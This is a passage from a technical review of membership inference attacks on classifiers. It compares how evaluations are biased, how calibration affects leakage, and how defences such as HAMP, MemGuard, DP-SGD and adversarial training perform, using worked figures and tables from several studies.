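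Some of this variation reflects real differences in exposure rather than measurement error. The 12 runs divided the images among the models differently, and an image's exposure depends partly on which similar images are in the training data with it. A flag that would disappear after retraining may also still be correct for the model the attacker is querying. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues say that instability across runs doesn't mean a deployed model is safe.

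### Two biases in the usual tests

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why the usual way of testing a membership inference attack can make it look stronger than it is.

One is that researchers draw the training sets of all their models from the same limited pool. If every model trains on half the pool, any two models have about half of their training examples in common. Their outputs then vary less than those of models trained on fresh data, so members and non-members look easier to tell apart. By a standard result from survey sampling, drawing N examples from a pool of N₊ multiplies the variance by roughly

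1 − N / N₊

which is 0.5 when each model uses half the pool.

If an example's log-odds follow bell curves for models trained with and without it, the AUROC of a simple threshold is

Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are really 1. The true AUROC is then 0.76. Halving both variances raises the estimate to 0.84, although training on the example changes the model no more than before.

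The simplest correction divides the measured variance by 1 − N / N₊. This also inflates the variation that comes from random starting weights and other features of training unrelated to the pool. A more careful correction separates this variation from the variation due to the pool by training models on two different fractions of the pool. On census records, the simple correction tended to underestimate the attack when the fraction was large, and the careful one usually came closer to the true value. On photographs of tissue samples, both worked well.

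The other bias comes from applying one threshold to the pooled scores of many people. The resulting FPR is an average over people, but someone disputing a verdict would want to know their own rate. An average of 0.1% could mean that everyone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, or that a tenth of people have a one-in-a-hundred chance and the rest have none.

Jälkö and colleagues correct this by measuring each score as offline LiRA does, in standard deviations above the mean score from models trained without that person's data. If the scores follow bell curves, any given threshold produces the same false positive rate (FPR) for everyone. In tests on census records and CIFAR-10, pooling the uncorrected scores overstated the average true positive rate at an FPR of 1%. With 64 shadow models, the corrected scores came close to the reference value, which was computed with 4,096.

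Both biases probably affect the LiRA results above, because Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained each model on half of a fixed pool and used one threshold for all images.

### Is membership inference a practical threat?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that these attacks are only a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. It assesses 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, against four conditions that a dangerous attack should meet. The review comes from the same research group as the LiRA experiments, which it cites, so it isn't independent support for them.

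| Condition | Requirement | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| Little overfitting | Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| Reliable verdicts | PPV of at least 95% at a base rate of one tenth | 16 of 61 combinations |
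| Affordable attack | At most one additional model and a modest number of queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

No combination met all four conditions. The table supports the complaint that researchers have often attacked models nobody would deploy, but it is weaker evidence that attacks on deployed models fail. Many of the original papers left out the figures needed to judge overfitting. The overfitting condition also relies on accuracy, so the baseline CIFAR-10 networks would pass it with an accuracy gap of 6.3 points despite a loss ratio of 71. The compute condition compares the attack with the training of the target, which can make an attack look demanding even when it needs little compute. Training all 256 CIFAR-10 models took Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues about 29 hours on one consumer graphics card.

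The review's fifth condition concerns the training data. If the data cover an entire population, everyone already knows who is a member. Otherwise, someone else may share the details that the attacker knows, so the person identified can plausibly deny being the one in the data. This objection is reasonable when the attacker knows only someone's age, sex and postcode, but weaker when the attacker has a medical scan or a long record that fits nobody else. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer accept that membership alone can be sensitive when the data come from, say, an addiction treatment programme, and such data can reveal something about the people included without covering everyone with an addiction.

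*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) also distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker needs to know. In its tests on a model of patient histories, the outputs for 10,000 training and test patients did not clearly separate the two groups, even with 1,024 entries from each history. It argues that detecting membership isn't necessarily a privacy risk, especially with de-identified data, but becomes much more serious if a few entries are enough or if those entries point to one person.

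Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also argue that sensitive fields such as medicine need accurate, well-regularised models, which leak least. This may not hold where data are scarce. They accept that a shortage of data can bring back the gap in loss that attackers exploit, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small hospital cohorts often produce models with high memorisation.

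### The most exposed people

An attack with a low average success rate can still expose a few people with near certainty, and privacy audits are meant to protect those people too. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) objected that average results don't support conclusions about individual records. Jälkö and colleagues report that in a 2024 demonstration by Aerni and colleagues, the attack's average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1% for each record, but its TPR for the most exposed record was 99.9%.

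This makes a flag on that record more reliable. If the chance of membership is one in a hundred beforehand, a flag on the exposed record is right 91% of the time, compared with 29% for a flag with the average TPR. LiRA's average success does fall after regularisation, but that doesn't show that every member is now hard to identify. The loss ratio is also an average, so it has the same limitation.

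Tests can misjudge individual risk even when they report a separate figure for each record. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in the Averages* that the usual method wrongly classified a substantial number of records as low-risk. That method draws a new dataset for each test model, so a record's score is an average over many possible datasets. A record that is typical of most of these datasets may stand out in the one the developer used. Guépin and colleagues instead keep the dataset fixed except for the record being tested, and vary only the network's random starting weights.

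Measuring one person's risk at a very low FPR takes a lot of computation. With 256 shadow models, 128 of which exclude a given record, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.8%, so the models can't directly measure a rate of 0.1% for that record. Jälkö and colleagues suggest using each record's AUROC instead, calculated from the bell-curve formula. This is probably more stable with fewer models, but it can miss a leak that happens only rarely.

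## Does making a model less confident protect its training data?

Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence protects a model's training data. Some argue that it does, because an attacker can't easily tell training examples from other inputs when the model is nearly certain about all of them. Others argue that high confidence on training examples reveals that they were used in training, and that training a model to be less confident reduces this leak. Both groups have supporting experiments, but they changed different things and used different attacks.

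### Non-members that also score near 1

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, argued that overconfidence acts as a natural defence. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Stanford Dogs, which contains dog photographs sorted by breed. For each target network, they trained one shadow model with the same design and procedure on separate images. They then ran three attacks, none of which used the correct label. The first used the highest score, the second used the entropy of the output, and the third used a small neural network that read the three highest scores.

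One target model, a ResNet-18, classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and 69.4% of test images. The attack that used the model's highest confidence score flagged 92.3% of members, but also 44.8% of non-members. It also flagged more than a third of the images in STL-10, none of which came from CIFAR-10. On Stanford Dogs, the test photographs that the attack wrongly flagged had an average top score of 0.9985, compared with 0.758 for those it correctly rejected. Even among photographs of cats, the wrongly flagged ones averaged 0.997. Hintersdorf and colleagues also generated new dog pictures with an image generator, and the attacks flagged many of them, so the number of possible false positives is in principle unlimited.

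They supported the argument with a theorem based on Hein and colleagues' result that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network drives the highest score towards 1. An attack that flags every score above some threshold therefore flags almost any non-member that is scaled up enough. The same reasoning applies to attacks that use a threshold on entropy, but not to every attack that uses a trained network. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which ordinary images can't.

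These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an attack to prove in court that a company trained on data it had no right to, one of the uses Hintersdorf and colleagues discuss. They are less relevant to the risk to members, because someone who wants to know whether a particular dog photograph was in the training data has no reason to test cats or scaled images.

An attacker who knows the correct breed could also learn more from the same outputs by checking whether each prediction is right. The ordinary Stanford Dogs network misclassified about 40% of test photographs but only 1.5% of training photographs. If the attacker has equal numbers of members and non-members and labels every misclassified photograph a non-member, 96% of those labels will be correct, however confident the network was.

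More importantly, the three attacks apply the same rule to every image. They have no reference models to show how confident a network would be about a given image if it hadn't trained on it. Confidence scores of 0.995 and 0.9999 are both close to 1, but their log-odds are 5.3 and 9.2, and LiRA can use that difference. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Jebreel and Sánchez tested, LiRA identified the most members from the most overconfident ones. An attacker may not always need to train reference models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* reports that examples similar to the target can provide much of the comparison that reference models would.

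### Better calibration with and without more leakage

Hintersdorf and colleagues then changed the confidence of the Stanford Dogs network in four ways. Two were meant to improve calibration. These were label smoothing during training, at a level of 0.1, and a Laplace approximation applied to the trained network, which treats the last layer's weights as uncertain and accounts for that uncertainty in the prediction. The other two, a temperature of 10 and a stronger penalty on large weights, were meant as defences.

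| Network | Test accuracy | ECE | AUROC, highest score | AUROC, three highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7% | 25.1% | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Label smoothing | 64.7% | 5.8% | 0.856 | 0.862 |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 5.6% | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| Temperature of 10 | 59.7% | 51.0% | 0.698 | 0.796 |
| Weight penalty | 48.2% | 11.9% | 0.618 | 0.619 |

Label smoothing made the network better calibrated and more accurate, but it also made the training data easier to identify. The attack that uses the model's highest score found 82% of members, down from 84%, but wrongly flagged only 24% of non-members, down from 39%. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 38.8 to 35.0 percentage points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have expected the attack to become less effective.

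Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between calibration and privacy, but their own table contains a counterexample. The Laplace approximation lowered the calibration error as much as label smoothing did, yet the attacks worked no better than before. Better calibration alone therefore can't explain why label smoothing increased leakage.

The distribution of scores suggests a better explanation, which is that training holds only the members' scores close to their smoothed target. In the ordinary network, the scores of training photographs, test photographs and cats all peaked near 1 and overlapped heavily. Label smoothing separated the groups and doubled the earth mover's distance between members and non-members, which is the average amount by which one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's.

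Each result comes from a single training run with a fixed random seed, so a difference as small as 0.001 is not meaningful. Label smoothing has a much larger effect, and the attacks also became more precise against a ResNet-18 trained with it.

### The gap, the level and the spread

*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict this finding. It derives upper limits on the advantage of an attack like LiRA and concludes that a larger calibration error makes the attack more effective. But its definition makes calibration error almost the same as the gap between members and non-members.

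They consider one example and two groups of models, one trained with it and one without. Let b be the average true-class confidence in the first group and a the average in the second. Zhu and colleagues assume that a equals the true probability of the label, so that models that never saw the example are right on average about how uncertain it is. They then define the relative calibration error as

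Δ = (b − a) / a

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, Δ is 0.2. An ordinary overconfident network violates the assumption because it is also too confident about examples it has never seen, so its ECE can be high even when its Δ, measured as a gap, is small.

To get a limit on the advantage, they assume that the confidence scores in each group follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions for lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Let n measure how closely the models in a group agree. If the attacker sees only the true-class confidence, the main part of the limit can be written as

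advantage ≲ √( n × (b − a) × (log-odds of b − log-odds of a) )

Further terms matter when n is small. If a and b are equal, the limit is zero whether both are 0.5 or 0.99, so high confidence alone leaks no information in this model.

The level of confidence affects how much a given gap reveals. With n = 100, a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a limit of 0.20, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives 0.84. Around 0.50, confidence typically varies by about 0.05 from one model to another, so a rise of 0.01 is hard to notice. Around 0.98, it varies by only about 0.014. A gap therefore reveals more when it is large relative to this spread, which can be smaller when confidence is near 1.

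Zhu and colleagues also examined two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a photograph too blurred for even an expert to be sure of the breed. In their formula, this uncertainty weakens the attack, partly because they assume the relative error Δ stays fixed. With Δ = 0.2, an example with a = 0.5 has a gap of 0.10, while a noisier one with a = 0.2 has a gap of 0.04.

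Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data, makes models trained on different samples disagree more. This lowers n and weakens the attack. It seems to conflict with the result of Chen, Wang and colleagues, described earlier, that images with high epistemic uncertainty leaked more. Both results can hold because Zhu and colleagues change n while keeping the gap fixed. In a real network, scarce data would probably also widen the gap by making each training example affect the model more.

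The amount of output matters too. In their analysis, an attacker gains most from the full list of scores, less from the true-class confidence alone, and least from a decision set, which lists every label whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The difference between the limits for the first two grows with the number of classes. In simulations with ten classes, decision sets revealed most at a threshold of about 0.6. They reveal little at thresholds near 0, where the set contains every label, or near 1, where it is usually empty.

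The theory needs more testing on real models. Zhu and colleagues checked that a Dirichlet distribution fits the scores of two image networks trained on 4,000 images each, but in their main simulations they drew the scores from the assumed distributions. The simulations agree well with the limits, but this only tests the mathematics, not how trained networks behave. The limits are also looser than necessary because Zhu and colleagues use a weak form of Pinsker's inequality, which relates two measures of the difference between distributions. The usual form would halve the simplified limit given above.

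### Hiding the scores

Lowering the network's confidence did not weaken every attack in the Stanford Dogs test. A temperature of 10 reduced average confidence on test images to about 9% without changing the network's weights. The attack that used the highest score became weaker, and the AUROC of the entropy attack fell from 0.782 to 0.608, but the attack that used three scores did slightly better than before.

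An attacker can undo a higher temperature with only a few scores, because the logarithm of the ratio between two scores is the difference between their logits divided by the temperature T. With logits of (3, 1, 0) and a temperature of 10, the scores are about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Raising each to the tenth power and dividing by the sum of the results gives back the original 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An attacker who sees the full list and knows or can estimate the temperature can therefore recover the original scores with only some loss of precision. Someone who sees only the highest of many scores can't recover the rest, so the temperature does hide something from them, but it also makes the confidence scores meaningless to honest users.

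Rounding permanently discards information. If a service reports two decimals, every score of 0.995 or more becomes 1.00, and LiRA can no longer distinguish log-odds of 6 from log-odds of 9. But rounding mainly protects examples that leak little anyway. The unusual photograph in the earlier LiRA calculation had average log-odds of 6 in models trained on it and 3 in models that weren't. Those values round to confidences of 1.00 and 0.95, so LiRA could still distinguish the two cases.

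MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds noise to each list of confidence scores. It chooses the noise much as an attacker constructs an adversarial example, but to fool a membership attack network. The predicted label stays the same, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) reported that on the shopping records, MemGuard cut the share of members that an attack network found from 14.4% to 8.8%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also slowed each prediction by more than 300 milliseconds.

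None of these methods changes what the model has learned. Even if a service returned no scores, an attacker could still use its predicted labels, including how easily they change when the input changes.

### HAMP

Chen and Pattabiraman argue that the main membership attacks all exploit overconfidence on training examples in some way. Their defence, HAMP, makes two changes to training and one to the output.

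HAMP replaces the usual training target, which puts all the probability on the true class, with one that spreads much of the probability equally over the other classes. The developer chooses a number γ between 0 and 1, and the target's entropy must be at least γ times log K, the largest entropy possible with K classes. For the shopping records, with 100 classes and γ = 0.8, the true class gets about 0.34 and each other class about 0.007. Label smoothing uses the same kind of target but usually moves much less probability away from the true class. The smoothing level that gave the best accuracy on these records was 0.03, which leaves the true class with 0.97.

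HAMP also adds a reward for high entropy to the loss:

loss = (mismatch between target and prediction) − α × (entropy of the prediction)

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction equals the target. The entropy term discourages confident predictions even where the model doesn't match its target closely.

The third part applies when the model is in use. For each query, HAMP also runs the model on a randomly generated input, such as an image of random pixels. It rearranges the scores from the random input to match the order of the real ones, then returns the rearranged scores. If the real scores are (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and the random input gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the user receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The classes keep their ranking, but the confidence doesn't reflect how sure the model was about the real input, so a hospital could no longer use it to decide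 which scans a doctor should check.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested nine attacks on five datasets. Their attacker knew half of the target's members and an equal number of non-members. For LiRA, the attacker also trained 128 shadow models using the same defence as the target. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the most successful attack found 13.5% of members of undefended models and 0.8% of members of models defended with HAMP, averaged over the datasets. HAMP reduced test accuracy by an average of 0.46 percentage points. The table gives the share of members found on the three datasets where they also tested label smoothing.

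| Data | Attack | No defence | MemGuard | Label smoothing | HAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | Attack network | 14.4% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Shopping records | LiRA | 1.9% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Hospital records | Attack network | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Hospital records | LiRA | 3.9% | 2.7% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack network | 6.2% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiRA | 3.6% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

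On every dataset, label smoothing weakened the attack network and strengthened LiRA. Whether smoothing appears to protect the training data or expose it therefore depends on which of the two attacks is run. LiRA may have improved because smoothed targets push members' confidence toward a fixed value, so it varies less from one model to another. LiRA measures that variation for each example.

The attack network did well against undefended models partly because the attacker was unusually well informed, and could train the network on known members of the target model's own training set.

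Chen and Pattabiraman's tests on the shopping records, in which they added HAMP's parts separately, don't quite support the idea that low enough confidence protects the training data, although HAMP's results might suggest it.

| Parts of HAMP | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.9% | 14.4% |
| Softer targets | 94.6% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Entropy term | 98.1% | 81.1% | 3.4% |
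| Replaced output | 99.4% | 80.9% | 8.5% |
| Softer targets and entropy term | 91.1% | 81.2% | 1.9% |
| All three | 91.1% | 81.2% | 0.4% |

The softer targets alone left 4.8% of members exposed, slightly less than the 5.8% exposed to LiRA with ordinary label smoothing, although the smoothed model was far more confident and had a test accuracy of 85.6%. The two changes to training together also cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 18.5 to 10.0 percentage points. HAMP therefore made the model fit its training data less closely as well as less confidently, and the tests don't separate the two effects. Hiding the scores then reduced the share of members exposed from 1.9% to 0.4%.

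Chen and Pattabiraman also report that HAMP almost eliminated the difference in entropy between members and non-members, which fell from 0.187 to 0.006 on the shopping records. A smaller difference alone doesn't show that the groups became harder to tell apart, because raising the temperature far enough would shrink it too. The measurement probably also includes the replaced output, since the average entropy with HAMP on CIFAR-100 was 4.1, far above the 2.3 of the training targets.

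Lowering confidence further eventually made the model much less accurate. On the shopping records, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of members found by only 0.02 percentage points, from 0.40% to 0.38%, while test accuracy fell from 81.2% to 66.7%. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced accuracy to 33%.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested five defences that lack a mathematical guarantee, including HAMP. They changed the usual test by adapting LiRA to each defence and measuring the attack's success only on canaries, which are examples added to the training data to imitate the most vulnerable ones.

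They illustrate the need for canaries with a deliberately absurd defence that outputs 1 if one particular image was in the training data and 0 otherwise. It gives that image no privacy. But in a test that averages over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it raises the true-positive rate by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, so it looks almost perfectly private.

With the new tests, Aerni and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of the five defences had understated leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the defences effectively protected the most vulnerable examples. Similarly, many gains from defences against adversarial examples disappeared once attackers took the defence into account.

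An obvious way to try to get around HAMP is to ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels, which HAMP's output step leaves unchanged. A model can return unconfident scores for every input and still have memorised some of its training data. In Chen and Pattabiraman's tests, label-only attacks found almost no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but they did no better against undefended models, so this is weak evidence that HAMP stops labels from revealing membership.

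HAMP did well in one demanding test. Chen and Pattabiraman let the attacker add eight wrongly labelled copies of each of 250 target images to the CIFAR-10 training data, which makes the originals stand out. The attacker then identified 52.4% of members when the model was undefended, but only 0.34% when it used HAMP. Because HAMP replaces only the confidence scores, an attack that uses just the predicted labels could still succeed.

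### Limiting what the model learns from each example

The weight penalty in the Stanford Dogs test weakened all three attacks, including the one that temperature didn't affect. It also reduced accuracy on the training photographs from 98.5% to 74.1%, so the network had learned fewer details specific to them. Test accuracy fell by 11.5 percentage points, which makes this setting unattractive. The milder combination of methods that Jebreel and Sánchez used on CIFAR-10 reduced leakage without that loss of accuracy.

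Differential privacy also limits what the model learns from each example, but with a guarantee. The version that researchers use for neural networks adds a small allowance, δ, to the e^ε limit described earlier. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any possible set of outcomes E, it requires

P(outcome in E with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in E without it) + δ

and the same with the two datasets exchanged. If E is the set of models that an attacker would flag, the inequality becomes

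TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

for that example. When the false-positive rate is 0.1% and δ is negligible, no attack can find a member more than 0.27% of the time at ε = 1, or 5.5% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the limit is above 100%, so it promises nothing at this false-positive rate. Where the guarantee does apply, it covers every example, however unusual, and every attack, whether it uses scores, labels or the model's weights.

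The usual training method is DP-SGD. At each step it computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total. With a maximum length of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This limits how much an unusual example can change the model, and the noise obscures the influence that remains. The procedure doesn't use the model's confidence, so if members end up with confidence similar to that of non-members, it is because no single example could change the model much.

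DP-SGD greatly reduces accuracy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 60% at ε ≈ 1, compared with over 99% without privacy, and note that exceeding 80% required ε ≈ 8. In Chen and Pattabiraman's tests on the shopping records, DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced LiRA's success to 0.26%, but test accuracy fell from 80.9% to 54.1%.

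Weaker settings can still help in practice. On the same records, limiting gradients to a length of 10 without adding noise reduced the share of members found from 14.4% to 3.9% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A limit of 1 reduced the share to 0.67% but lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Neither setting has a finite ε, and Chen and Pattabiraman considered both inferior to HAMP.

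Aerni and colleagues found the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10. They tuned a modern version of DP-SGD for accuracy, with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, and compared it with the five other defences at an accuracy of at least 88%. DP-SGD protected the canaries best. Differences in the data, the version of DP-SGD and the choice of examples may each explain some of the disagreement. The choice of examples may matter because DP-SGD shortens gradients, which limits the influence of the examples that would otherwise affect the model most, and a test on canaries measures how well those examples are protected.

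Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that scores each example with the privately trained model and removes outliers during training. They prove that the formal privacy guarantee stays the same. Earlier researchers had planted canaries in the data and shown that the real leakage of DP-SGD can come within about 30% of its theoretical limit. With the filter, tests with planted images measured almost no leakage, and accuracy barely changed.

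The filter protects an unusual example by keeping the model from learning from it, which could make the model worse for small groups of people whose data look unusual. Modi and colleagues found that this effect was mild when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples. They also caution that their result could mean either that filtered training is more private than the theory predicts or that existing tests can't detect what still leaks.

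## Do adversarial vulnerability and membership leakage rise and fall together?

Adversarial vulnerability and membership leakage often move in opposite directions. Within one model, predictions on training examples tend to be harder to change than predictions on new examples, so an attacker can treat a stable prediction as a sign of membership. Across models, adversarial training makes predictions harder to change but usually makes membership easier to infer. Exceptions suggest that this trade-off comes from how current methods fit their training data and may be avoidable.

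### Inferring membership from labels alone

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) uses only predicted labels to estimate each example's Euclidean distance from the decision boundary. The attack classifies an example as a member if this distance exceeds a threshold, which the attacker sets with a shadow model. Misclassified examples get a distance of zero.

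In the two-class linear classifier described earlier, this distance is proportional to the log-odds, so it ranks inputs in the same order as confidence. If the weight vector has Euclidean length 4, a member with confidence 0.98 is 0.97 from the boundary, and a non-member with confidence 0.88 is 0.5 from it.

The HopSkipJump attack can measure the distance using only the predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves it along the boundary towards the original. A simpler way is to add random noise to many copies of the example and count how many the model still classifies correctly. For the linear classifier, the expected share of correct classifications is Φ(distance / σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value and Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier. With σ = 0.5, the model would correctly classify about 97% of the member's noisy copies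 and 84% of the non-member's.

The approach also worked on deep networks, which aren't linear. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with up to 10,000 images, the distance attack was at least as accurate as an attack that used the full list of scores. Combining the distance attack with a test of rotated and shifted copies gave better results than both attacks, though Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not give the score-based attack the same extra queries. On data other than images, the noise version came within four percentage points of the score-based attack, using 10,000 queries. MemGuard, which disguises the scores but keeps the labels, barely affected the label-only attacks.

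These results suggest that members tend to be farther from the decision boundary than non-members. But the networks had small training sets and overfitted heavily, and the attacks became weaker as the training sets grew. The results are also average accuracies, which don't measure how well the attacks work at low false-positive rates. In the tests of HAMP described earlier, label-only attacks found almost no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

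Using the same threshold for every example may be part of the reason. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) compared several attacks using a memorisation score. This is the probability that a model classifies an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability when it hasn't. An unusual photograph that models classify correctly 95% of the time after training on it, but 20% of the time otherwise, has a score of 0.75.

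Attacks that apply a single threshold to confidence or loss were least likely to identify the members with the highest memorisation scores, and attacks that apply one to distance probably miss them too.

### Six defences against adversarial examples

If members are harder to perturb than non-members, training that makes members even harder to perturb could expose them more. Song and colleagues tested this with six defences and three image collections: Yale Face (photographs of 38 people), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for Yale Face and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

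Three of the defences train on adversarial examples. Standard adversarial training uses projected gradient descent to find them. Distributional training replaces the strict limit on each change with a penalty on its size. TRADES adds a term to the ordinary loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered images.

Song and colleagues ran two membership inference attacks on each network. The first thresholded the network's confidence in the true class for the clean image. The second altered the image to make the network misclassify it, then thresholded the remaining confidence in the true class. For both, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, which slightly favours the attacker. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

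| Data | Training | Adversarial accuracy, training / test data | Attack on clean image | Attack on altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 4.5% / 2.9% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Yale Face | Standard adversarial | 99.0% / 77.6% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Yale Face | Distributional | 83.3% / 55.1% | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| Yale Face | TRADES | 99.4% / 83.9% | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 4.4% / 4.1% | 57.1% | 51.0% |
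| Fashion-MNIST | Standard adversarial | 96.9% / 68.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Distributional | 67.6% / 51.6% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 90.1% / 72.4% | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% / 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 96.1% / 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distributional | 40.6% / 25.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 76.1% / 46.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

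On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training raised the attacker's best advantage over random guessing from 14.9% to 51.3%. The robust networks had lower average confidence but still leaked membership, because their confidence differed between members and non-members.

Altering the image helped the attacker identify training images for most of the robust networks, but not for ordinary ones. An ordinary network misclassifies almost every altered image, whether or not it trained on the original, so the alteration erases the difference in confidence between training images and others. A robust network is more likely to classify an altered image correctly if it trained on the original. The distributional CIFAR-10 network is an exception among the robust networks, probably because it misclassified about 60% of its training images once they were altered.

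An attacker can learn still more by pushing the image towards each wrong class in turn, because the results indicate how close the image is to several boundaries. Song and colleagues pushed images towards all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and trained a small network on the resulting scores. Averaged over the ten true classes, this attack was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a threshold on a single altered image.

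The effect isn't limited to pictures. On data from smartphone motion sensors, adversarial training increased the attacker's advantage from 10.7% to 20.3%.

### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

The standard CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of test images. An attacker could therefore alter each image adversarially and call it a member if the network still classified it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this method would be right (96.1% + 53.4%) / 2, or 74.7%, of the time. This accuracy is close to that of the best threshold on the confidence remaining after the attack, so most of the leak comes from robustness the network learned only for its training images.

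This gap is much smaller on clean images. The network classified 100% of clean training images and 87.3% of clean test images correctly, so the correctness attack would be right only 56.4% of the time. Yet an attack that thresholds clean confidence was right 74.9% of the time. The margin-consistency results may explain this. If a robust network's clean logit margin tracks distance to the boundary, its confidence on a clean image already indicates whether that image would withstand an attack.

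Adversarial training also makes a network depend more on each training image. Song and colleagues removed 60 CIFAR-10 images from training, ten at a time, and retrained the networks. The adversarially trained networks' confidence on the removed images changed more than the ordinary networks' did.

The earlier linear example suggests why. One training step on an example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the true-class confidence. At a score of 5, 1 − p is about 0.007, so ordinary training on the example barely changes the weights. If the worst permitted change to the input lowers the score to 1, 1 − p rises to about 0.27. An adversarial training step then changes the weights about 40 times as much as an ordinary one, even though the classifier is already confident about the clean version.

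Longer training can make this worse. In robust overfitting, adversarial accuracy keeps rising on the training data after it has stopped improving or begun to fall on new data. A developer who tracks only clean accuracy could miss the growing gap.

### Verified defences

The other three defences that Song and colleagues tested train the network on a guaranteed bound on the worst case instead of the worst change an attack finds. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and calculates the resulting range for each layer in turn. Abstract interpretation can track more complex shapes than ranges, and the duality method gets its bound by solving a simplified optimisation problem.

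Each method gives a lower bound on the true-class confidence over all permitted changes, and an attacker can use that bound as a membership score. The table compares this attack with the two earlier ones.

| Data | Defence | Verified accuracy, training / test data | Clean image | Altered image | Verified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | Duality | 96.4% / 68.9% | 55.9% | 60.4% | 64.5% |
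| Yale Face | Abstract interpretation | 43.3% / 18.1% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 67.1% |
| Yale Face | Interval bounds | 89.6% / 36.8% | 60.5% | 66.3% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Duality | 61.8% / 61.5% | 50.6% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Abstract interpretation | 69.7% / 68.9% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Interval bounds | 79.2% / 74.2% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 52.7% |

On Yale Face, the attacker's advantage against the network trained with interval bounds was 52.1%, about 4.5 times its advantage against the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the three networks trained with verified defences leaked less than the ordinary network, for which the attacker inferred membership with 57.1% accuracy. The Fashion-MNIST results therefore don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that all six defences increase leakage.

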